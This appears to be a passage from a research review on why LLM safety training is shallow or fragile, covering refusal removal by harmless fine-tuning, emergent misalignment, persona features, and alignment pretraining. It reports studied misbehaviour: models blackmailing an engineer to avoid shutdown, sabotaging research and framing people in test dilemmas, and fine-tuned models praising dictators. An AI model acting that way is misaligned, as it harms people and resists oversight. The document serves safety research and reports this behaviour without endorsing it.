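| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attack success | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Attack success | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

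Ordinary SFT made all three models refuse many harmless requests, yet left them the most vulnerable to attack. Gemma distinguished harmful from harmless requests far better when its training responses included reasoning, but that version still failed against 38.6% of a harder set of attacks, compared with 3.4% for ORPO.

The methods also changed how the models compute refusal. Researchers have traced refusal to low-dimensional structure in the activations, though later studies cited by Nguyen and colleagues found several independent directions instead of one. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced main directions separating harmful from harmless prompts that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation peaked in a band of layers when they were trained with SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network when they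 were trained with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, determines how a model computes refusal, but their experiment does not fully separate the two. The SFT runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, and the written reasoning is also extra training data. The results do show that models can learn to refuse in different ways, with different errors. The researchers' criteria for safe alignment were that refusal should be spread across the network, separable from general ability and easy to correct with small edits, and none of the methods met all three.

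The shallow effect of safety training, concentrated in the first few tokens, comes from a common way of doing the training, since 256 examples of recovery were enough to remove much of the shallowness from a finished model. Safety training does make it unusually easy for a model to learn only how to begin a refusal, because refusals are so uniform and the base model can finish one by itself. Mathematics problems offer no comparable shortcut, since a good opening doesn't supply the rest of the solution.

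Training could make refusal deeper in this sense without creating new features. A model could learn to recover by connecting an existing feature for harmful text to refusal at every position. This would change many more tokens, but it would still be feature reweighting.

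## Why does later fine-tuning undo safety training?

A developer can accidentally weaken an aligned model's refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, such as math problems. Some researchers take this as a sign that the safety training was shallow. Whether they are right depends on how the refusals disappear and what remains in the model afterwards.

### How much safety harmless data can remove

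Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They gave copies of each model extra safety training until the copies complied with none of the harmful requests in the test, then fine-tuned both the original models and the copies on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

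| Model | Extra safety examples | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| | 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| | About 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| | 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| | About 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

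LoRA limited unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 24.5%, but after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples the range was 9% to 59%. People can also deliberately remove safety training from open-weight models, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training consistently defeats existing defences.

One possible cause is a few unusual examples whose gradients oppose safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two methods to pick the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. Training on these examples usually reduced the loss of safety but didn't prevent it. Llama still answered 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples.

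### Interference with fixed features

The simplest explanation comes from the theory of lazy training, in which one training step on a harmless prompt $x'$ changes an output on a dangerous prompt $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$. Training on harmless prompts therefore leaves refusal unchanged only if the kernel between the two kinds of prompt is close to zero, or if the changes happen to cancel.

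Keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the output on $x'$ by 1. The shortest movement of the weights that does so changes the output on $x$ by

$$\frac{K(x,x')}{K(x',x')}.$$

If every gradient were 100 times as long, the weights would need to move only a hundredth as far, but this ratio would stay the same.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend this reasoning to several training examples. They define *spillover* as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other set of prompts. For lazy training with a squared loss, they prove that it is at least

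$$c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $r$ lists the model's initial errors on the new examples, and $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of their gradients. To fit the examples, the weights have to move a distance of at least about $\|r\|/\sigma$. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ is the least that the other outputs change, per unit of movement, in any direction the new gradients span.

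In experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, spillover tracked this overlap rather than the similarity of the inputs. The theorem is only weak evidence about language models, because its bound weakens as the number of examples grows and none of the experiments used a language model. Spillover also includes any change in the outputs, whether a refusal is reworded or disappears.

A model can lose its refusals while keeping every feature, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores each possible opening of a response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A feature for danger gives refusals a score of 14 on dangerous requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model's usual style of answer scores 8 on every request, and a different style scores 4, so the model refuses 99.7% of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on harmless requests then raises the second style's score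 from 4 to 15 on every request. The model now refuses only 27% of dangerous requests, although the danger feature still gives refusals a score of 14. The feature was inactive on the harmless requests, so training on them did not change its connection to refusal.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama. They applied the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words scored highest at each layer at the start of a response. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the scores of refusal words still rose through the network, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm largely intact but disrupts the route from that representation to refusal.

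They also copied the safe model's final-layer activation at the first position of the response into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the loss. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow that layer, so the copy would restore nearly everything whichever layer caused the loss. The result does show that changes to the output matrix contributed very little.

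### When the safe directions do not stay safe

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fine-tuning run can start at right angles to the directions that safety depends on and still turn towards them. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions, an unrelated update should be almost at right angles to all of them, for the same reason that random changes rarely push a model out of its safety basin.

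They identify the sensitive directions with the *Fisher information matrix* $F$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new responses to safety prompts is about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta ,$$

so the directions in which $F$ is large are those where a small step changes safety behaviour most. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

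$$-\,t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g + \dots$$

If $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But $Hg$ can have one, and the movement it causes grows as $t^2$. The damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$. Doubling the length of a short training run then multiplies the damage by 16, compared with four if the first step points in a sensitive direction.

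For example, a model might have output $f = a(1+s)$, where $a$ is a weight for the new task and $s$ is a safety-critical weight. Both start at zero, and training has to raise $f$ to 1. At first, changing $s$ has no effect on $f$, so the gradient points entirely along $a$. Once $a$ is positive, raising $s$ also increases $f$. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$. In the linearised model, $f$ depends only on $a$, so $s$ never moves. The drift in $s$ therefore comes entirely from the change in the gradient features during training.

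Drift can also occur with fixed features. Suppose two training examples have outputs $a+s$ and $2a-s$, and training has to raise both from 0 to 1. At first, the examples push $s$ in opposite directions with equal force. The second output approaches 1 faster, so its push weakens first and $s$ begins to rise, even though the model is linear. Alignment collapse therefore doesn't prove that features change. It would prove this if every example's gradient, and not only their average, started at right angles to the sensitive directions, because a lazy model moves only along combinations of those gradients and so could never drift into a sensitive direction.

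Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, three harmless datasets raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to between 2.15 and 3.42, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. They did not measure $Hg$, which takes too much computation in language models, but they used $F$ to calculate how far each finished update lay in the sensitive directions. This calculation mostly separated the more dangerous datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

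These results link harm to movement in the sensitive directions, but they don't show that curvature caused the movement or that damage grows as $t^4$. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety structurally inevitable under their conditions. They also say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but training Llama with LoRA on two of the three harmless datasets left its harmfulness score at 1.10, no higher than before. The mechanism is plausible and gives a good reason to doubt defences that block a fixed set of directions, but the experiments don't show how often it is the main cause of the loss of safety.

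Guo and colleagues also used a version of the Fisher matrix, and found that safety training lowered its largest values about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised the largest value in part of the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a science quiz. They treat this rise as the reason refusal fails, but it may be only a symptom. Their matrix uses the squared gradients of a refusal's log-probability, which shrink as the refusal becomes more likely. In the earlier worked example, where refusal rises from 2% to 99.8%, the slope falls from 0.98 to 0.002 and its square by a factor of about 240,000. The matrix's values may therefore have fallen only because the model had learned to refuse, and risen later only because it was ceasing to.

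### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment is fragile because it rests on far less data than pretraining. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in few bits. They prove that when a model compresses a huge pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new one, enlarging the new dataset worsens compression of the other two at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more, and call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution *elasticity*.

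The theorem treats the three datasets as one mixture, weighted by size, but developers train on them in sequence. In a mixture of 10,000 parts pretraining data to one part alignment data, the alignment data would barely affect behaviour, even before the new data was added. In practice, alignment fine-tuning changes behaviour a great deal because it comes after pretraining. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the situation it is meant to explain.

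Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on varying amounts of safe conversation, then on unsafe conversation. Models with more safety training started out safer, but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The effect of more pretraining could also have come from the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that models become more sensitive to fine-tuning as the pretraining learning rate falls, and later checkpoints may have been trained at a lower rate as well as on more data.

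In another test, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on responses from the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse. This is only weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because loss depends partly on how predictable the responses are, and the earlier checkpoints may have produced more predictable text.

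### Alignment dynamics

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same reversal without giving pretraining data a special role. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token and training on one token has no direct effect on the scores of others, one step of SFT with learning rate $\eta$ changes $S$ by

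$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\,\big[\,D - S\,C_+ + (1-S)\,C_-\,\big].$$

$D$, the *driving force*, measures how much more the training data resemble the model's aligned responses than its unaligned ones. The other two terms make up the *rebound force*. $C_+$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned responses, given that the response is aligned, and $C_-$ is the corresponding sum for unaligned ones. Each sum is large when the model puts most of its probability for that kind of response on a few responses.

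Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the unaligned responses are spread evenly over 100 options, so $C_-$ is 0.01. If the model has only one way to refuse, $C_+$ is 1 and the rebound force is −0.90. With ten equally likely refusals, $C_+$ is 0.1 and the force is −0.09. Under this account, refusals are fragile because their wording is uniform.

The rebound force comes from the part of SFT that lowers the probability of the model's current responses. If the training data match those responses, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force. So the model doesn't revert on its own, and the formula doesn't depend on the amount of pretraining data.

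Huang and colleagues tested the effect of uniformity by training models to refuse the same harmful requests with four sets of responses, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on more uniform responses lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. Elasticity, as Ji and colleagues describe it, depends on dataset sizes, so it doesn't predict this difference.

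The accounts also differ on the effect of more safety training. Ji and colleagues found that it made safety fall faster during later fine-tuning, while Huang and colleagues saw a rapid fall however long the safety training had lasted. Guo's results for Llama match neither pattern, since 256 extra safety examples made the later loss of safety worse and 10,000 made it smaller.

The explanations differ most clearly on whether any trace of safety training remains. If a model returns to its pretraining distribution, none should remain once its behaviour is back where it started. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2 2B to be safe, reversing the training until its safety score matched the original, and measuring the probability it gave to the safe responses from the first stage. After the reversal, the typical token in those responses was about 40% more likely than in the original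 model if safety training had lasted 1,024 steps, and about 25% more likely if it had lasted 128.

Part of this increase may have nothing to do with safety, because both stages used the same kind of prompt and a longer first stage would probably take longer to reverse. Still, the result is evidence against a complete return to the pretraining distribution. Huang and colleagues consider their findings compatible with some tendency to return to it, but that tendency alone does not explain the trace.

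### From fragile to shallow

In Guo's experiments, fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Like the earlier changes to the weights in the worst directions, this damaged knowledge from pretraining as well as safety. Fine-tuning on the same examples with LoRA lowered the score only to 65.3%. How much a model loses can therefore depend as much on how it is later trained as on how deeply it learned something.

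Models can also lose features, though in Luo and colleagues' small transformers this took far longer than a change in behaviour. When a model stops refusing within 100 fine-tuning examples, it has probably stopped using features it still represents.

A better test compares how quickly a model regains the lost behaviour with how quickly a similar model that never had it learns it. Jain and colleagues' wrapper experiments included such a control, and the old ability returned faster than the control model learned it.

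Guo and colleagues restored refusal with very few safety examples. Ten brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. But they didn't run the same test on a version of the model that had never had safety training, so we don't know how many examples it would have needed. They checked for side effects with general multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't show whether the restored models refused harmless requests.

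They found that starting the response with an apology also reduced unsafe answers, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy trained with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy trained with 10,000. They argue that the model must have kept its safety knowledge, because a fixed opening adds none. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from base models, which can finish a refusal without any safety training. The difference between the two copies is more interesting, because it suggests that some effect of the longer safety training survived the later fine-tuning.

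Huang and colleagues came closer to a proper relearning test. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the score returned to its original level, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned, both for safety and for positive or negative film reviews. When relearning began, both scores were less than half a percentage point from their original levels, so a head start in behaviour can't explain the difference in speed.

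Fast relearning shows that a trace of the earlier training remains, but not that the trace is a new feature. Huang's theory predicts fast relearning even though it assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable throughout fine-tuning. A lazy model could keep changed connections between old features that have no visible effect until the relevant training resumes. Slow relearning would be stronger evidence that the later training had erased what the model learned.

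It also helps to compare safety training with non-safety fine-tuning of the same size. If later training removes both equally easily, fine-tuning is fragile in general. The film-review experiments in both papers suggest this, since later training reversed changes in tone much as it reversed safety training.

By contrast, Guo and colleagues report that safety is unusually fragile. They fine-tuned the two models on science questions and on news, then on the same 100 harmless instructions. The models' scores on the science and news tasks fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points, far less than refusal did. But the models could already do these tasks before any of this fine-tuning, and the first round had added little for the second to remove.

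| Task | Model | Before | After task training | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

In three of the four cases, the final score was lower than before any task training, so no measurable gain from fine-tuning remained. Qwen's news knowledge was the only case with a large improvement that mostly lasted. A fair comparison would require teaching a model a refusal and an equally new but harmless habit, with the same number of examples and the same change in log-odds, and then applying the same later training to both.

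### Suppressing knowledge and never teaching it

Research on dangerous knowledge provides a control that most studies of refusal lack, a model that never learned the content. Developers can try to remove a topic from a finished model, which researchers call *unlearning*, or leave it out of the pretraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Ideally, a model retrained without the content would not recover it, because there would be nothing to recover.

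O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biology that could serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on the topic, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

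Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies between studies. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model regained its missing knowledge within 350 steps after strict filtering, and within 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on a topic towards a random direction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with several kinds of filter in models with 1.8 billion parameters. Relearning took 13 times as many tokens after a filter that removed individual tokens as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after one that removed whole documents. The gap between filtering and unlearning grew with model size.

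These results support the view that training after pretraining often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. They are only indirect evidence about refusal, because a model can stop refusing without any change in the information it stores. Filtering pretraining data cannot replace safety training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the removed information when a prompt supplied it. A model that lacks information about a danger may also be worse at recognising requests that involve it.

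Training can also make a topic harder for a model to learn than if the model had never seen it. *DETER* (2026) filtered out documents on a topic and also actively suppressed learning about it during pretraining. At every model size, this made the topic more than twice as hard to teach later as filtering alone did. The speed of relearning therefore depends on both what a network has kept and how readily it learns the topic, so slower relearning doesn't always mean that training erased more.

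## What does behaviour in untrained situations show?

Researchers can judge how deeply alignment fine-tuning changed a model by putting it in situations that differ from its fine-tuning data. Unlike relearning tests, which measure what remains of the fine-tuning after further training, this method leaves the weights unchanged. If fine-tuning taught only a format, its effects should appear only in situations similar to the training examples. If it changed a general internal feature, such as one for the kind of character who is speaking, the effects should appear wherever the model uses that feature.

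But a widespread effect doesn't have to come from a new feature. Suppose a model's score for giving a harmful answer is a weighted sum of two features it already has. One has a strength of 1 on programming requests and 0 on all others. The second has a strength of $s$ on every request. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so training that raises the score on programming requests by 1 raises it on every other request by

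$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

This is the ratio $K(x,x')/K(x',x')$ that measured interference between harmless and dangerous prompts. It is 0.2 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.9 when $s$ is 3. Training on programming alone can therefore change the model's behaviour almost everywhere while both features stay fixed.

The spread of trained behaviour to new prompts would prove that features had changed only if every kernel value between the training examples and those prompts was zero before fine-tuning. The same is true of drift into the directions that safety depends on.

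### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

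A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen model specialised in code.

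Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that asked for it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't explain it by itself. The assistant's apparent intentions in the examples also mattered.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pretraining text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents, they picked the 1,000 whose activation on the test questions had increased most, and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled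 misbehaviour.

The strongest of these features responded in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that strengthening a bad one makes the bad answers in the training data more likely and also affects answers on other subjects.

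A version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse became about as misaligned as the version with that training, so a loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made a reasoning model broadly misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. This fits the idea that the reward strengthened something the model already had.

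These results favour feature reweighting. But a dictionary trained on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning created, so the experiment couldn't rule out such features. The ten latents also don't fully explain the misbehaviour. Different training sets led to different patterns of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such a persona. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so the activations differed only because of who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, the main directions of these differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

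Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed aligned because it learned little from fine-tuning.

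Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. This is close to a kernel measurement that uses Adam's version of the step. The first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers, slightly more than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. Across groups of prompts, the size of the push correlated with the change after training at 0.77 to 0.80. A link between bad code and general misbehaviour therefore existed before training, and misbehaviour can spread from one to the other without a new feature.

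That link doesn't explain everything, because the first step on ordinary chat pushed towards misaligned answers even more strongly. The trained models also didn't show the contrast Betley and colleagues had found between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

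### Features that lie close together

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an account based on feature geometry in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry*. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarise it, the proximity of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. Proximity can matter because many features have directions that are only nearly at right angles. If training adds an amount $\delta$ along one feature's direction $\phi_i$, the strength measured along another direction $\phi_j$ rises by

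$$\delta\,(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j),$$

when both directions have length 1. With a cosine of 0.2 between a feature for insecure code and one for malice, strengthening the first by 10 would strengthen the second by 2. This too would be feature reweighting, but it wouldn't need a shared persona behind both behaviours.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5 models, the more the activations for the training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. The activations before fine-tuning also explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but the result shows that the starting model partly determines where the misbehaviour spreads.

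Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in base and fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also blur the differences between the characters a model can play, rather than only strengthening one of them.

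### When the same data stays narrow

The spread also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on the insecure code with LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With full fine-tuning on the same data, 0.3% were, and the activations moved slightly away from the misaligned persona instead of towards it.

Their explanation is that strengthening the persona is a shortcut that makes insecure code more likely without teaching the model much about code. When all its weights can change, a model can learn the flaws themselves without the shortcut. If this is right, a broad effect can mean that the model learned less about its task, so breadth is not a reliable measure of how much it learned.

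They also tested whether the persona comes from pretraining or from later alignment fine-tuning, a question Nadaf left open. They took the persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that at least part of the persona comes from pretraining. Their measurements also distinguish emergent misalignment from a general return to the base model's behaviour. Fine-tuning moved the activations towards the base model whether or not the model became misaligned, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the persona direction.

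By contrast, training on bad medical advice made misbehaviour spread widely even with full fine-tuning, and about 24% of answers were misaligned. Steering the activations away from the persona during this training raised the rate to about 50%. Misbehaviour can therefore spread in ways other than by strengthening one existing feature. All these results come from one model family, and some from a single training run.

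### Teaching Claude why

Good behaviour can also spread to untrained situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models that sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

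| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice in a chat, whereas in the test the model itself faced the dilemma and could act using software tools. Despite this large difference, training on the advice data matched the result of training on dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

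The difference was clearer on tests that neither dataset resembled. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

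Training on situations unlike the test wasn't enough to reduce misalignment substantially. Claude had rewritten each response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The content of the responses therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situations.

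Another experiment trained a model on documents in the style of pretraining text, some discussing the constitution and others telling stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

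These effects are too widespread to describe as a change of format. But Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so the effects don't show that training created new features. The researchers say the stories make the characters that the base model represents more aligned on average, which sounds like the reverse of emergent misalignment. They regard the constitution as new knowledge, but a model could learn new facts about Claude and connect them to an existing feature for a principled character.

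Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, most of whose first attempts also had narrow effects. Even their better methods did not generalise fully. After training on the constitution, a model answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what "you" believe. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the test gave it a name other than Claude, so some of its safety training may have been tied to the name.

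### Alignment material in pretraining

If fine-tuning draws on characters learned in pretraining, developers could try to improve those characters at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

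Adding the documents to the base model's training reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios they didn't. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

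The effect therefore outlasted alignment fine-tuning, but the comparison favours pretraining because the documents were about deception and power-seeking, which the test also covered, while the safety examples in SFT and DPO were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests. The documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. If good characters from pretraining had replaced the bad ones, narrow training should have had fewer bad characters to strengthen.

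OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers took a base model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

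The copies still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. The researchers suggest that training on either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could matter more than how the stories end.

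The results from OpenAI and Anthropic may differ because of the reinforcement learning that followed training on the documents. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, whether or not the model kept acting like the AI systems described in its documents. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in describing one character in detail and explaining its reasons. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

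### Data that reaches beyond its context

In both the harmful and the helpful cases, training changed behaviour most widely when the data carried information about the assistant's character. Training on insecure code had a wide effect when the code implied bad intentions, and a much smaller one when the user had a good reason to ask for it. Training on good actions in a dilemma had little effect until the responses also explained the reasons for them. The explanation narrows down what kind of character would act that way. Without it, the action fits many characters, including one that behaves well only in that kind of situation.

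Varied training data also helps behaviour carry over to untrained situations. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects caused more general misalignment than the subjects' separate effects could explain. Kutasov and colleagues saw faster improvement on their dilemmas when they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. With varied examples, a rule tied to one subject or format no longer fits all the data.

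The effect of the data's form is less predictable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to human-written texts. Fine-tuning on those texts didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. An answer in a conversation shows how the assistant behaves, while a document may only show that such behaviour exists. Yet Anthropic found that documents taught Claude the constitution better than conversations did. Documents may be better for teaching a model facts about a character, and conversations for teaching it to act as that character.

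Training on unrelated good data can make a change look smaller than it is, because the model can then pass a wide range of tests and still misbehave in the context where it learned to. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment with 35 training steps, each using four examples of either secure code or correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites similar findings by Dubiński and colleagues, in which emergent misalignment no longer appeared in general tests after later harmless training but remained on prompts that resembled the original training data.
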